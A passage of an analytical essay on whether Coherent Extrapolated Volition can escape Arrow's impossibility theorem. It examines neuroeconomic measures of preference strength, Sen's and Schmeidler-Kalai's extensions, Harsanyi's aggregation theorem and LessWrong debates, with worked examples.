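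Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, suspected something like this in 2011. He found Muehlhauser's claims about the brain plausible but worried that they were "dangerous oversimplifications", and he asked for a peer-reviewed paper. He pointed out that economists would cite such a paper heavily if they took the claim seriously.

The economist Colin Camerer was more favorable to the underlying science. In *A Review Essay about Foundations of Neuroeconomic Analysis by Paul Glimcher* (2013), he calls the neural evidence for a simple model of valuation and comparison quite strong. Muehlhauser therefore had fairly good grounds for saying that brains encode strength of preference. However, the evidence comes mostly from experiments with juice, snacks and small sums of money, and preferences among these are very different from a preference between futures for humanity.

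### Wanting and approving

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, raised a different problem in the comments on Muehlhauser's post. He worried that the firing rates measured something closer to "wanting", when CEV should use something closer to "approving". Wanting moves a person to act, while approving means endorsing a desire, or its object, on reflection.

A preference measured in a person's brain can differ from that person's volition. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) gives the example of Mary, who desires cake but wishes she didn't. Her neurons might still fire quickly when she sees the cake. Yudkowsky's example of Fred is a worse case, because a reading from his brain could show a strong preference for killing Steve even though that isn't part of his volition.

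Better instruments would not remove this difficulty, because neuroeconomists define subjective value by its connection with choice. Wu and Glimcher expect it to match what people choose, apart from random variation, even when those choices are inconsistent. Glimcher (2022) also warns in *Efficiently irrational* that "rational", as economists use the word, is neutral about morality and perhaps about well-being, so someone can be perfectly rational in the pursuit of heroin. An accurate reading of that person's neurons would presumably show a high subjective value for heroin.

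One valuation system in the brain repeats whatever worked before, while a more sophisticated one considers where an action will lead. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that if people would endorse only the second system on reflection, researchers might be able to extract a consistent utility function from it and ignore the rest. But it is uncertain whether the brain divides so neatly. Glimcher cites three meta-studies, covering hundreds of experiments in total, as evidence that emotional and deliberate evaluations feed into a single representation of value.

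Even if the brain divided cleanly into systems, Alexander's point would still hold, because a system that plans ahead can plan how to get heroin. On this proposal, a system's values qualify for use in CEV if people would endorse them, and the machine can't determine that from a firing rate.

### How other options change the rate

Even if the machine has found only preferences that people approve of, it still needs the firing rate for an option to remain constant as long as the preference does. In many experiments, the rate changes while the preference stays the same.

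In *Integration of Sensory and Reward Information during Perceptual Decision-Making* (2010), monkeys chose between two targets that could carry different rewards. When one target's reward was kept high, parietal neurons on average fired faster for that target if the other was worth less. *Flexible control of representational dynamics in a disinhibition-based model of decision-making* (2023) reports a similar pattern with several targets. Firing rose with the amount of water at a cell's own target and fell with the total amount at the others. A model with two adjustable numbers accounted for 96% of the variation.

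The model belongs to a family called *divisive normalization*, in which a cell's input is divided by a total that includes the inputs for the other options. In Glimcher's version, the firing rate for option 1 is

*v*₁^α / (*M* + Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ^α)

where *v*ᵢ is the input for option *i*, *w*ᵢ is a weight, α controls the shape of the curve and *M* reflects what the chooser has come to expect. The formula makes good use of cells that can fire only so fast, because it spreads their limited range over the options that matter at the moment.

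It makes a poor common unit, as Ann, Ben and Cal can show. Take the simplest case, where *M* is 0 and α and all the weights are 1, and multiply the results by 100. Use their earlier utilities as the inputs. Each person's rates then add up to 100 pulses per second, whatever is on offer:

| | Only A and B on offer | A, B and C on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | A 62.5, B 37.5 | A 62.5, B 37.5, C 0 |
| Ben | A 0, B 100 | A 0, B 52.6, C 47.4 |
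| Cal | A 100, B 0 | A 16.7, B 0, C 83.3 |
| Total | A 162.5, B 137.5 | A 79.2, B 90.1, C 130.7 |

When only futures A and B are available, A has the higher total. When C is added, B overtakes A, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. This violates Muehlhauser's own independence criterion, so if the machine added up rates of this kind, it would break one of the conditions that the natural unit was supposed to preserve.

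A defender could answer that the machine should take its readings at an earlier stage, in the brain areas that store values. Wu and Glimcher report that firing there for one option does not depend on which others are available. But it does depend on what the chooser has been offered recently. In *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017) studied monkeys choosing between different amounts of two juices. Orbitofrontal cells that track the value of a juice adjust to the range on offer. If the range doubles, each extra drop adds half as much to the firing rate. The rate that represented two and a half drops when the maximum was five would represent five drops when the maximum was ten.

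Rustichini and colleagues tested whether the monkeys compared these rates directly by doubling or halving the range of one juice partway through each of 220 sessions. A direct comparison should have shifted the relative value of the two juices by a factor of two. The relative value hardly changed, with an average ratio of 1.006 between the two halves of a session, so the monkeys' preferences stayed stable even though the rates that encoded them changed. The researchers concluded that the circuit corrects for the adaptation at a later stage.

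People show similar effects, and the correction is not always complete. In an experiment that Glimcher describes, hungry volunteers stated the most they would pay for each of 30 snacks. They then spent 300 trials bidding only on snacks they valued highly, or only on ones they valued little. When all 30 snacks were offered again, people who had been bidding on their favorites bid less than they had at first, and the others bid more. The shift faded over about 45 trials. *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative* (2025) describes two experiments in which a total of 98 people learned the values of three options. They gave lower estimates of the two better options' values when the worst option was more valuable. The effect was about two-thirds of a standard deviation for the best option and somewhat smaller for the second. Brain activity also depends on context.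 In *Adaptive Value Normalization in the Prefrontal Cortex Is Reduced by Memory Load* (2017), the same increase in a safe payment raised people's prefrontal activity more when the setting involved less risk.

Researchers disagree about the mechanism, and some of the best-known findings have not replicated well. In 2014 Chau and colleagues reported that people chose more accurately between two options when a third, which they saw briefly but could not choose, was more valuable. Divisive normalization predicts the opposite. *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making* (2018) repeated the task with 31 people and found that valuable distractors made choices worse. Five years later, *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making* (2023) found "little consensus" on whether a distractor helps or harms. Researchers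 also disagree about where normalization happens. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* (2018) presents evidence for it in one of the brain areas that store values, but *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (2023) calls such evidence scant and finds that the formula describes human learning poorly.

These disputes don't help Muehlhauser much. The 2023 critics of divisive normalization reject one formula for relative value but accept that relative coding occurs in many species and situations. Another formula would change the arithmetic in the table, but the rate would still depend on context.

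The context can even determine which cells respond. Elston and Wallis (2025), in *Context-dependent decision-making in the primate hippocampal–prefrontal circuit*, trained two monkeys on a task in which an option's value depended on the current state. Many orbitofrontal neurons encoded value in one state but not the other. Muehlhauser had already moved some way toward this view by 2012, when he and Helm wrote that the brain usually encodes value relative to a changing reference point. They described human values, as encoded in the brain, as "dynamic, complex, and difficult to specify".

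### From one brain to another

If a monkey's brain can correct for a change of range, perhaps the machine could too, by working out how each person's neurons had adapted and recovering the stable preferences underneath.

This is feasible for one brain because the monkey chooses between the juices. In one session that Rustichini and colleagues describe, a drop of the better juice was worth 4.1 drops of the other. Researchers can use that figure to match the firing rates for the two juices, however the cells have adapted. They have no such figure for two brains, because no circuit weighs Ann's pulses against Ben's, and neither of them ever makes a choice that would reveal the exchange rate. Once the machine has corrected Ann's readings until they predict her choices, it has a set of utilities for Ann with an arbitrary zero and unit, which von Neumann and Morgenstern could have derived from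 her choices alone.

Neuroeconomists Wu and Glimcher conclude that neural readings "cannot be measurements of utility itself", because a firing rate is a unique number and a utility is not. Researchers in their field instead look for signals that rise linearly with utility. The slope of that line can differ between two people who would make the same choices.

A commenter called roystgnr showed how much could depend on that steepness. Suppose he gained the power to modify himself and first multiplied all his utilities by 100. He would make the same decisions as before but have many more "votes" in any collective decision. If Ann did this, her preference for A over B would grow from 0.4 to 40 and outweigh Ben's opposite preference of 1. Living neurons can't fire fast enough to allow much of this, but CEV deals with extrapolated people, who exist only in the machine's model, where the biological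 limit need not apply. Yudkowsky also wants the extrapolation to make people more like the people they wish they were, so it has to allow some changes of this general kind.

One person's reading may also depend on how another person is doing. In *Social comparison affects reward-related brain activity in the human ventral striatum* (2007), pairs of people in neighboring scanners did the same estimation task for money. Activity in a reward area of one person's brain changed with how much the other person was paid. If Ann's reading for a future reflects how well Ben does in it, the machine can't treat that reading as a measure of Ann's gains alone.

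Wei Dai's objection would apply even if none of these problems existed. He allowed that a brain might use one particular set of numbers of the infinitely many that represent the same preferences. But he thought it "morally indefensible" to combine people's preferences on that basis, because nobody deserves more influence for having neurons that fire faster. Muehlhauser replied that he did not know how to solve the problem and that it was beyond the scope of his post. The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli later argued against the broader project in *The Futile Search for True Utility* (2013), which gives empirical and conceptual reasons to doubt that economists should build decision theory on a neural notion of utility.

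Neuroscience can still give the machine more than a ranking. The machine might learn from Ben's brain that he barely distinguishes B from C and cares a great deal about avoiding A, and it might learn this more reliably than by asking him. That is enough to challenge the premise that the only inputs are rankings, but it does not show whether Ben's dislike of A should outweigh Ann's liking for it. The distance between a person's worst and best futures could count the same for everyone, or it could count for more in people who feel more intensely, but choosing either rule would be a moral decision.

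## Checking whether cardinal utilities are enough

The most common reply to the objection is that Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, so it can't apply to a machine that also knows how strongly each person wants things. Muehlhauser illustrated cardinal preferences with the phrase "A is 2.3x better than B!", but von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities don't provide such ratios. On Ann's original scale, where A is 1 and B is 0.6, A looks about 1.67 times as good as B. On the equivalent scale where they are 15 and 11, it looks only about 1.36 times as good. The ratio depends on where we put the zero, which her preferences don't determine.

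In a comment on lukeprog's post, Wei Dai pointed out that combining Ann's preferences with Ben's means combining two infinite families of equivalent utility functions. Wei Dai saw no obvious natural way to do this and called it an open problem. Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, asked why anyone should expect a unique way to exist.

### Changing Ann's unit

The simplest method is to add up the three people's utilities for each future. The table shows the totals with Ann's original numbers and with her numbers multiplied by 1.8 or by 10.

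| Ann's numbers multiplied by | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 | C |
| 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.08 | 1.9 | B |
| 10 | 10.2 | 7 | 1.9 | A |

Ann's preferences are the same in all three rows, yet any of the futures can win. C wins if the multiplier is below 1.5, B wins between 1.5 and 2, and A wins above 2. In roystgnr's example, somebody deliberately inflated his own utilities to gain influence, whereas here the outcome changes without anyone trying to influence it. A programmer who writes down 10, 6 and 0 for Ann instead of 1, 0.6 and 0 has recorded the same preferences, but the machine brings about a different future.

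Adding a constant to Ann's numbers would not change the ranking, because it would raise all three totals equally. Ranking options by summed utilities therefore requires everyone's utilities to have a common unit, but not a common zero.

Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that no formula can both give the same answer whatever units the programmer chooses and meet the rest of Arrow's conditions.

### Sen's extension of the theorem

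Sen let the rule take utility functions instead of rankings. A profile is then a table of numbers like the one for Ann, Ben and Cal, and the rule turns each table into a ranking for the group. Unrestricted domain now covers every possible table. Ordering, the Pareto condition and the ban on dictators keep their meaning.

Cardinal utilities make the independence condition less demanding. Arrow's version requires the group to rank *x* against *y* the same way in two profiles whenever each person does. The cardinal version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires this only when each person assigns *x* and *y* the same numbers in both profiles. A rule may therefore treat a profile in which Ann slightly prefers *x* to *y* differently from one in which she strongly prefers *x*.

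A rule that adds up people's utilities meets all these conditions. Sen then added *non-comparability* to express the idea that utilities have meaning only on each person's own scale. The group's ranking must stay the same when we multiply any person's utilities by a positive number and add a constant, even if we use different numbers for different people. With this condition, the impossibility returns for any finite group of at least two people and at least three options.

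To prove it, take two profiles in which everyone ranks *x* against *y* alike, though perhaps with different numbers. Consider one person, whose utilities are *u* in the first profile and *v* in the second. If this person is not indifferent between *x* and *y*, let

*a* = (*v*(*x*) − *v*(*y*)) / (*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)) and *b* = *v*(*x*) − *a* × *u*(*x*).

The person ranks *x* and *y* the same way in both profiles, so both differences in the fraction have the same sign and *a* is positive. The function *au* + *b* therefore represents the same preferences as *u*, and it assigns *x* and *y* the same numbers as *v* does. If the person is indifferent between *x* and *y*, we can let *a* be 1 and choose *b* to make the numbers match.

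We rescale everyone's utilities in the first profile in this way. By non-comparability, the group's ranking does not change. The rescaled profile has the same numbers for *x* and *y* as the second profile, so by independence the group ranks *x* against *y* the same way in both. The group therefore also ranks them the same way in the first and second profiles. This means that the group's ranking of *x* against *y* depends only on how each person ranks them, and the other information in the utilities has no effect. This is Arrow's original condition, so by his theorem the rule has a dictator.

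The example below shows what is lost. In the second profile, Ann's preference for A over B spans nine-tenths of her utility range, while Ben's preference for B over A has become mild.

| | First profile | First profile, rescaled | Second profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A 1, B 0.6, C 0 | A 1, B 0.1, C −1.25 | A 1, B 0.1, C 0 |
| Ben | A 0, B 1, C 0.9 | A 0, B 0.2, C 0.18 | A 0, B 0.2, C 1 |
| Cal | A 0.2, B 0, C 1 | A 0.2, B 0, C 1 | A 0.2, B 0, C 1 |

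A sensible rule might put B above A in the first profile, where Ben has so much at stake, and A above B in the second. Sen's conditions forbid this because the first two columns describe the same preferences and the last two have the same numbers for A and B.

On a private scale, a preference has no strength by itself. Ann's gap of 0.4 between A and B means only that this gap is two-fifths as large as her gap between A and C. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) observe in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* that a meaningful comparison of gains requires at least three measurements, but independence lets the rule use only two.

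Letting the rule use information about a third future when it ranks two does not avoid the problem. Suppose there are four options, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, and we require independence only for sets of three. If two profiles agree on *x* and *y*, unrestricted domain lets us construct another that agrees with the first on *x*, *y* and *w*, and with the second on *x*, *y* and *z*. The weaker condition then forces the group to rank *x* against *y* in the same way in all three profiles, which implies independence for pairs. D'Aspremont and Gevers, who credit the idea to Julian Blau, show that this works for sets of any size from two up to one less than the number of options. A rule can therefore avoid independence for pairs only if it is free to use information about every option at once.

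Sen's proof assumes that any table of numbers can occur, but gambles rule some tables out. If the options include an even chance of A or C, for example, Ann's utility for that gamble has to be 0.5. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, credit Philippe Mongin with showing in 1994 that Sen's result still holds for such options. Hanson was therefore wrong to suggest on the Extropians list that expected-utility preferences escape Arrow's theorem, and Sen's result supports Morrow, who had conceded only that comparisons between people would escape it.

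### The theorem behind the 2013 post

*A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* relied on a different theorem. The economist Paul Samuelson conjectured in 1967 that Arrow's result would still hold if individuals and society both had von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences* (Schmeidler and Kalai, 1977) proved a version of this.

Their rule receives each person's whole family of equivalent utility functions and returns another such family for the group. This is closer to CEV than Arrow's setting, because a machine that acts under uncertainty needs to know which gambles to take, and a ranking of certain futures would not tell it. The theorem applies to any profile of such preferences over at least four outcomes, under these conditions:

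- *Pareto*: if everyone prefers one certain outcome to another, so does the group.
- *Cardinal independence*: the group's preferences among gambles on some of the outcomes depend only on people's preferences among gambles on those same outcomes.
- *Continuity*: a small change in people's preferences produces only a small change in the group's.

Any rule that meets them copies one person's preferences in every profile, gambles included.

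Requiring four outcomes rather than Arrow's three makes little difference to the objection. With only A, B and C, a rule could always rank the three futures as Ann does and let Ben's and Cal's utilities decide how close B comes to her best future. Ben and Cal could then affect which gambles the group takes, so the rule would not copy Ann entirely, but she would still be a dictator in Arrow's sense on any choice between futures that are certain.

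It's less clear whether the theorem needs continuity. According to Schmeidler and Kalai, Samuelson's conjecture is false without it. Three years later, *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences* (Hylland, 1980) commented on their article, and Brandl and Brandt report that Hylland showed continuity to be unnecessary. Both can be right only if their versions of the other conditions differ. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) also cites Hylland's result alongside Schmeidler and Kalai's as evidence that Arrow's negative conclusion extends to von Neumann-Morgenstern preferences.

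The same 2021 paper gets a positive result by replacing independence with the condition that if two separate groups both prefer *x* to *y*, the combined group does too. The rules that meet this condition and the others in the paper attach a positive weight to each possible individual preference and add up the weighted utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so it doesn't settle what Ann's multiplier should be.

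Brandl and Brandt find an exception for people with very simple preferences. They require a rule to treat everyone alike and to meet versions of the Pareto condition and independence. If people have von Neumann-Morgenstern preferences, such a rule exists only when each person divides the futures into two classes and is indifferent within each. The rule is then approval voting, which counts how many people put a future in their better class. Ben's preferences are close to this, since he hardly distinguishes B from C, but Ann's are not.

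*The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (2026) is a recent parallel. It begins with an impossibility result for ordinal preferences, based on a condition called representative consistency. Because rankings might have been too coarse, it then examines expected-utility preferences and proves that the impossibility remains.

### Two kinds of continuity

The 2013 post notes that Arrow's theorem and von Neumann-Morgenstern utility theory both have a continuity axiom. It concludes that Arrow's problem would arise for any AI that modeled people with such utilities, and that CEV could avoid it only by modeling human preferences without a continuity axiom.

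Two different axioms are called continuity. In utility theory, continuity is a condition on one person's preferences. If Ann prefers A to B and B to C, there must be some probability, say 0.6, at which she finds a gamble that gives A with that probability and C otherwise as good as getting B for certain. She would violate the axiom if she always chose B over the gamble, however small the risk of C.

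Schmeidler and Kalai's continuity is a condition on the aggregation rule. If Ben's utility for C falls from 0.9 to 0.89, the group's preferences should not jump. This differs from the continuity axiom for individual preferences, which Schmeidler and Kalai's individuals already satisfy because they have von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. Their summary calls continuity of the aggregation rule an "additional axiom". *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) presents the two conditions a few pages apart, one for a preference ordering and the other for the function that combines people's utilities.

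The escape the post recommends therefore fails. If the machine modeled Ann without the individual axiom, there might be no probability at which she was indifferent, and so no number for B. The machine would then have less information about her than before. Dropping the axiom on the rule would not help either, if Hylland was right. The post is still right that cardinal preferences alone do not defeat Arrow's theorem, but Sen's proof, which does not rely on continuity, gives a sounder reason.

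Commenters on the post understood that the axiom concerned the rule, and they had doubts about it. To say that a small change has a small effect, we need to define which preferences are close to each other. Qiaochu Yuan pointed out that under Schmeidler and Kalai's 1977 definition, no other preferences are close to total indifference between outcomes. Suppose we shrink Ann's numbers toward zero, to 0.1, 0.06 and 0, then to 0.01, 0.006 and 0. Her preferences stay the same at every step until the numbers all reach zero, when she becomes indifferent. However small the numbers get before then, she is still as far from total indifference under this definition as she was at the start. Yuan would have chosen a different definition, and another commenter, Nisan, agreed that Schmeidler and Kalai's was "totally the wrong topology". This would be a serious criticism if the theorem depended on continuity.

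### "We just added the utility functions"

Yudkowsky had asked in the same discussion what would go wrong if "we just added the utility functions, ignoring scaling". The post's author replied that, besides the point about fragile values, this would fail at least one of Arrow's criteria.

Nisan and Yuan gave better answers. Nisan explained that Schmeidler and Kalai allow the rule to know people's utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit. To add them, the machine first needs a procedure for picking one function from each person's family, such as setting the worst outcome to 0. By the theorem, any procedure of this kind must either be discontinuous or give different answers when we remove some of the outcomes. Nisan listed three reasons why Yudkowsky might not care:

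- he might not need a deterministic rule;
- he might not need a continuous one;
- he might accept that the answer depends on which outcomes are under consideration.

The reason about continuity fails if the theorem holds without that axiom. Giving up determinism could mean letting a randomly chosen person decide, which few people would want for a single decision about the whole future. The remaining reason amounts to giving up independence, because a scale set by each person's worst and best outcomes changes when one of those outcomes is removed.

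Yuan pointed out a possibility missing from Nisan's list. Yudkowsky's wording suggested that people have actual utility functions, with meaningful units. Schmeidler and Kalai's theorem does not cover that case, since they treat all the functions in a person's family as interchangeable. Someone willing to use the actual functions can add them without violating independence. The post's author accepted the correction and apologized.

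Yuan warned that this choice creates another problem, *utility monsters*, beings whose utilities are so large that everyone else's hardly count. Another commenter, gwern, thought they would matter in practice because people would have an incentive to become one, just as they have an incentive to stuff ballot boxes. A third, hairyfigment, imagined someone finding a person with easily satisfied desires and making them a utility monster "by a trick of measurement". The last row of the first table shows this happening with Ann.

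The commenter jacobt proposed giving each person a fixed weight, perhaps 1 for everybody. Even equal weights don't make the method neutral, because the result also depends on the numbers they multiply. With those weights, the machine chooses C if the programmer writes 1, 0.6 and 0 for Ann, but A if the programmer writes 10, 6 and 0. By fixing both the weights and the numbers, the programmer decides how much Ann's gains count against Ben's. The method satisfies Arrow's conditions only because somebody has already made that comparison.

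### What each comparison allows

Economists distinguish several kinds of comparison that a common scale might allow. If we can compare *levels*, we can say that Ann in future C is worse off than Cal in future A. If we can compare *differences*, we can say that Ann gains more from a move from B to A than Ben loses. We may be able to make either comparison without the other. In 1977, d'Aspremont and Gevers worked out which rules go with which kind of information, and later surveys, including the encyclopedia entry on social choice, follow much the same scheme.

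The table assumes that the rule must also meet Sen's version of Arrow's conditions. The table's *leximin* rule ranks futures by how well off the worst-off person is, breaking ties by comparing the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. It refines *maximin*, which is based only on the worst-off person. The philosopher John Rawls made maximin famous, though he applied it to basic goods such as income and liberties, not to utility.

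| What the machine can compare between people | Changes to the numbers that must not matter | Rules this allows | Ann, Ben and Cal, if their first numbers share a scale | The same, if Ann's should be ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A separate unit and zero for each person | Dictatorship (here, Ann's) | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Levels | Any change that preserves order, the same for everyone | Maximin and leximin (here, leximin) | C, B, A | B, C, A |
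| Differences | One unit for everyone, a separate zero for each person | Sums, with or without weights (here, without) | C, B, A | A, B, C |

Only the dictatorship gives the same answer in the last two columns. Leximin and the sum rightly give different answers, because the columns describe different facts about how Ann's gains or living standards compare with other people's.

Adding utilities satisfies independence here because the totals for A and B don't include anyone's utility for C. In Arrow's proof, Ann alone prefers A to C, and she wins. Once utilities are comparable, that result carries over only to profiles where each person's utilities for A and C are unchanged. If Ben and Cal had more at stake, she could lose.

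The row for levels shows that strength of preference isn't necessary. Leximin works with purely ordinal information, as long as that information covers all the people together. The machine would need a single list that ranks nine positions, from Ann in A to Cal in C. D'Aspremont and Gevers (in their 2002 survey) give a formula for how much more information this list contains than separate rankings. Without ties, there are 216 possible profiles of separate rankings and 362,880 ways to order the nine positions. The single list is enough to avoid Arrow's conclusion even though it doesn't show how much better one position is than another, while cardinal utilities are not enough without comparisons between people.

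Stronger requirements narrow the choice of rule. In their 1977 paper, d'Aspremont and Gevers require that the rule treat everyone alike and that it prefer *x* to *y* whenever someone prefers *x* and nobody prefers *y*. If we keep independence and can compare only differences, the only rule left is the unweighted sum. If we can compare only levels, and people who are indifferent between all the options must not affect the result, the only rules left are leximin and its mirror image, which favors the best-off. D'Aspremont and Gevers call this a dictatorship of a rank: the worst-off or best-off position among people who aren't indifferent determines the decision, whoever occupies it.

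A meaningful zero can also help. If zero marked a life that was neither good nor bad, and the machine could tell who was above it, the machine could prefer futures with fewer people below zero and let a designated person break ties. The encyclopedia entry lists this as another rule that meets Arrow's conditions, but calls it less compelling than maximin or sums.

A shared zero adds no information if its position is arbitrary and each person still has a separate unit. We could then halve Ann's numbers, add 1 to everyone's, double Ann's, and subtract 1 from everyone's. Each step is permitted, but together they raise all of Ann's numbers by 1 and leave Ben's and Cal's unchanged, so her zero has moved relative to theirs. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove in general that this case is equivalent to having no comparisons at all.

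### The premise the reply has to reject

Whether the reply works depends on what "cardinal" means. *The Possibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1971), an article in the *Journal of Political Economy*, reports the common view that the paradox can be solved if social choice reflects the intensity of preferences, but adds that cardinal utility of this kind "subsumes some sort of interpersonal comparison". People who say that cardinal utilities escape Arrow's theorem often have in mind utilities that can be compared between people, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's method produces cardinal utilities without making them comparable in this way. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), a paper on systems with many agents, summarizes Sen's work as escaping the theorem through interpersonal comparisons.

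Someone raising the objection to CEV can therefore replace its second premise, that the procedure receives only rankings, with the weaker premise that the procedure receives no information comparing one person's preferences with another's. The machine may then know everything about how strong Ann's preferences are relative to one another, and likewise for Ben and Cal. The conclusion still follows if the other premises hold, with independence in Sen's version. Without its natural unit, Muehlhauser's reply does not answer this version of the argument.

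Yudkowsky's 2004 account of CEV conflicts with the new premise, because his case of the 10% and the 60% requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences, which Arrow would have rejected. D'Aspremont and Gevers accept such comparisons for the sake of the theory, but they warn in their 2002 survey that someone must first choose comparable utility functions for everyone, and that others may not agree with the choice. For Ann, Ben and Cal, that choice determines whether the machine brings about A, B or C.

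## Adding utilities and choosing the weights

In the top-rated comment under *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, Qiaochu Yuan wrote that a theorem the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 "seems more relevant than Arrow". Harsanyi's theorem applies to a machine that already has a utility function for the group. It shows what form that function must take if the machine is never to go against a preference everyone shares.

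The theorem also deals with risk, which CEV can't avoid because the machine wouldn't know exactly which future its actions would bring about. Arrow left his options unstructured, and Mongin and Pivato (2016) point out that the natural reading is that people are certain what each option is and agree on what it is.

Alex Mennen (2013), in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, had applied the theorem to CEV two months before Yuan's comment. He makes three assumptions:

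1. Every person, and the AI, maximizes expected utility.
2. If every person prefers one option to another, so does the AI. The options include gambles.
3. There is at least one pair of options for which everyone has the same strict preference.

It follows that the AI maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities, *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ. Each *u* is one of the many equivalent functions that describe a person's preferences, and each *w* is a fixed number. With any other utility function, there would be some possible situation in which the AI chose an option that everyone thought was worse than an alternative.

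One commenter asked why that should be decisive, since the AI might never face such a situation. Mennen replied that anyone who built such an AI would be tempted to add a special case making it do whatever was best for everyone. The AI would then no longer maximize expected utility, so it would violate the first assumption instead.

### The proof, and Mennen's change to it

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) gives a proof for two people with very little mathematics. Applied to Ann and Ben, it goes roughly as follows.

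Let *W*(*x*, *y*) be the AI's utility for a future that is worth *x* to Ann and *y* to Ben. Harsanyi required the AI to be indifferent between two options whenever every person is, so its utility can depend only on *x* and *y*. The zero point of the AI's utility scale is arbitrary, so let *W*(0, 0) be 0.

1. One coin toss leads to (*x*, *y*) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. Another leads to (*x*, 0) on heads and (0, *y*) on tails. Ann's expected utility is *x*/2 from either toss, and Ben's is *y*/2. Both are indifferent, so the AI must be too, and *W*(*x*, *y*) = *W*(*x*, 0) + *W*(0, *y*).
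2. A future worth (*x*, 0) is as good for both of them as a gamble that leads to (1, 0) with probability *x* and to (0, 0) otherwise. So *W*(*x*, 0) = *x* × *W*(1, 0), and the same reasoning works for Ben.
3. If we call *W*(1, 0) Ann's weight, *a*, and *W*(0, 1) Ben's weight, *b*, then *W*(*x*, *y*) = *ax* + *by*.

Future B, for example, gets 0.6*a* + *b*. The argument extends to Cal and to any larger population. But it requires every combination of utilities to be possible, such as a future that is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Ben. Harsanyi relied on this assumption without stating it, as Michael Resnik noticed in 1983. Other proofs don't need it, but they use harder algebra and don't always produce a unique set of weights.

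Mennen replaced Harsanyi's condition about indifference with his own second and third assumptions. Some readers might see no harm in an AI having preferences about things nobody else cares about, so he showed that his assumptions imply Harsanyi's condition. Suppose everyone is indifferent between *x* and *y*, and everyone prefers *g* to *h*. Everyone then prefers a gamble that gives *g* with a small probability *p* and *x* otherwise to one that gives *h* with probability *p* and *y* otherwise. The AI must therefore prefer the first gamble too, however small *p* is. But if it preferred *y* to *x* at all, it would choose the second gamble once *p* was small enough. So it doesn't prefer *y* to *x*, and swapping *x* and *y* in the argument shows that it doesn't prefer *x* to *y* either.

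The third assumption fails for Ann, Ben and Cal if A, B and C are the only futures. If Ann has a weight of 0.458, Ben 0.243 and Cal 0.299, every future has the same weighted total, about 0.518, and so does every gamble over these futures. A gamble that all three preferred to another would have a higher total, so they never all agree, and the AI could have any preferences without opposing all three. Mennen wrote that the assumption holds whenever people's utility functions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This isn't quite right, because Ann, Ben and Cal's functions are independent. In the comments he suggested requiring independence for the set of utility functions plus a constant function, which repairs the claim. In practice the assumption is safe, because there will be some future D that all three like less than A.

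### Why this does not contradict Arrow

Harsanyi's theorem concerns one profile. It tells us nothing about what the machine would do if Ben changed his mind, and the weights could be different in that case. Arrow's independence condition links the results for different profiles, so the proof in which one person ends up as dictator can't begin. (Whether CEV needs to worry about more than one profile is a separate question.)

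The theorem also leaves the weights open. These three sets all satisfy Mennen's assumptions once D is available, yet they lead to different futures:

| Weights for Ann, Ben and Cal | A | B | C | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.63 | C |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.56 | B |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.38 | A |

Weights of 1, 0 and 0 would also satisfy them, and the machine would then obey Ann. Mennen conceded in the comments that a weighted sum can still be a bad way of combining preferences. A stronger unanimity condition requires the machine to prefer *x* to *y* whenever somebody does and nobody prefers *y* to *x*. This excludes weights of zero but would still allow Ann a weight of 0.98.

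Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's weights depend on the profile, while utilitarians want the same weight for everyone in every case. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin 1994) answered with a version of the theorem that covers all profiles of von Neumann-Morgenstern utility functions. Adding an independence condition makes one set of weights apply to every profile, and also requiring the rule to treat everyone alike makes the weights equal. But the rule's ranking can change when Ann's utilities are multiplied by ten, so it escapes Arrow's theorem only by comparing the sizes of different people's gains.

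Philosophers disagree about whether Harsanyi's theorem itself supplies these comparisons. As Jake Nebel describes his view, John Broome thinks that when we judge whether a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another, we also determine which benefit is greater. Nebel disputes this. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with him that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies comparisons of well-being, since the numbers it adds are moral utilities that already include the weights. Even if Broome is right, his view wouldn't help the programmers much, because they would need to know whose benefit counts for more before they could use it.

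### Equality and unanimous gambles

Some of Mennen's readers wanted the AI to care about equality as well as the total. He answered that we value equality because we are averse to risk, and that people's utilities already include this aversion. The reply is partly right. If a person's utility is the square root of their well-being, two people with five units each have a total utility of about 4.5. If one has ten units and the other has none, the total is about 3.2, so adding utilities favors the equal outcome. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that the theorem links the right attitude toward inequality with the right attitude toward risk, but doesn't determine how averse to risk anyone should be.

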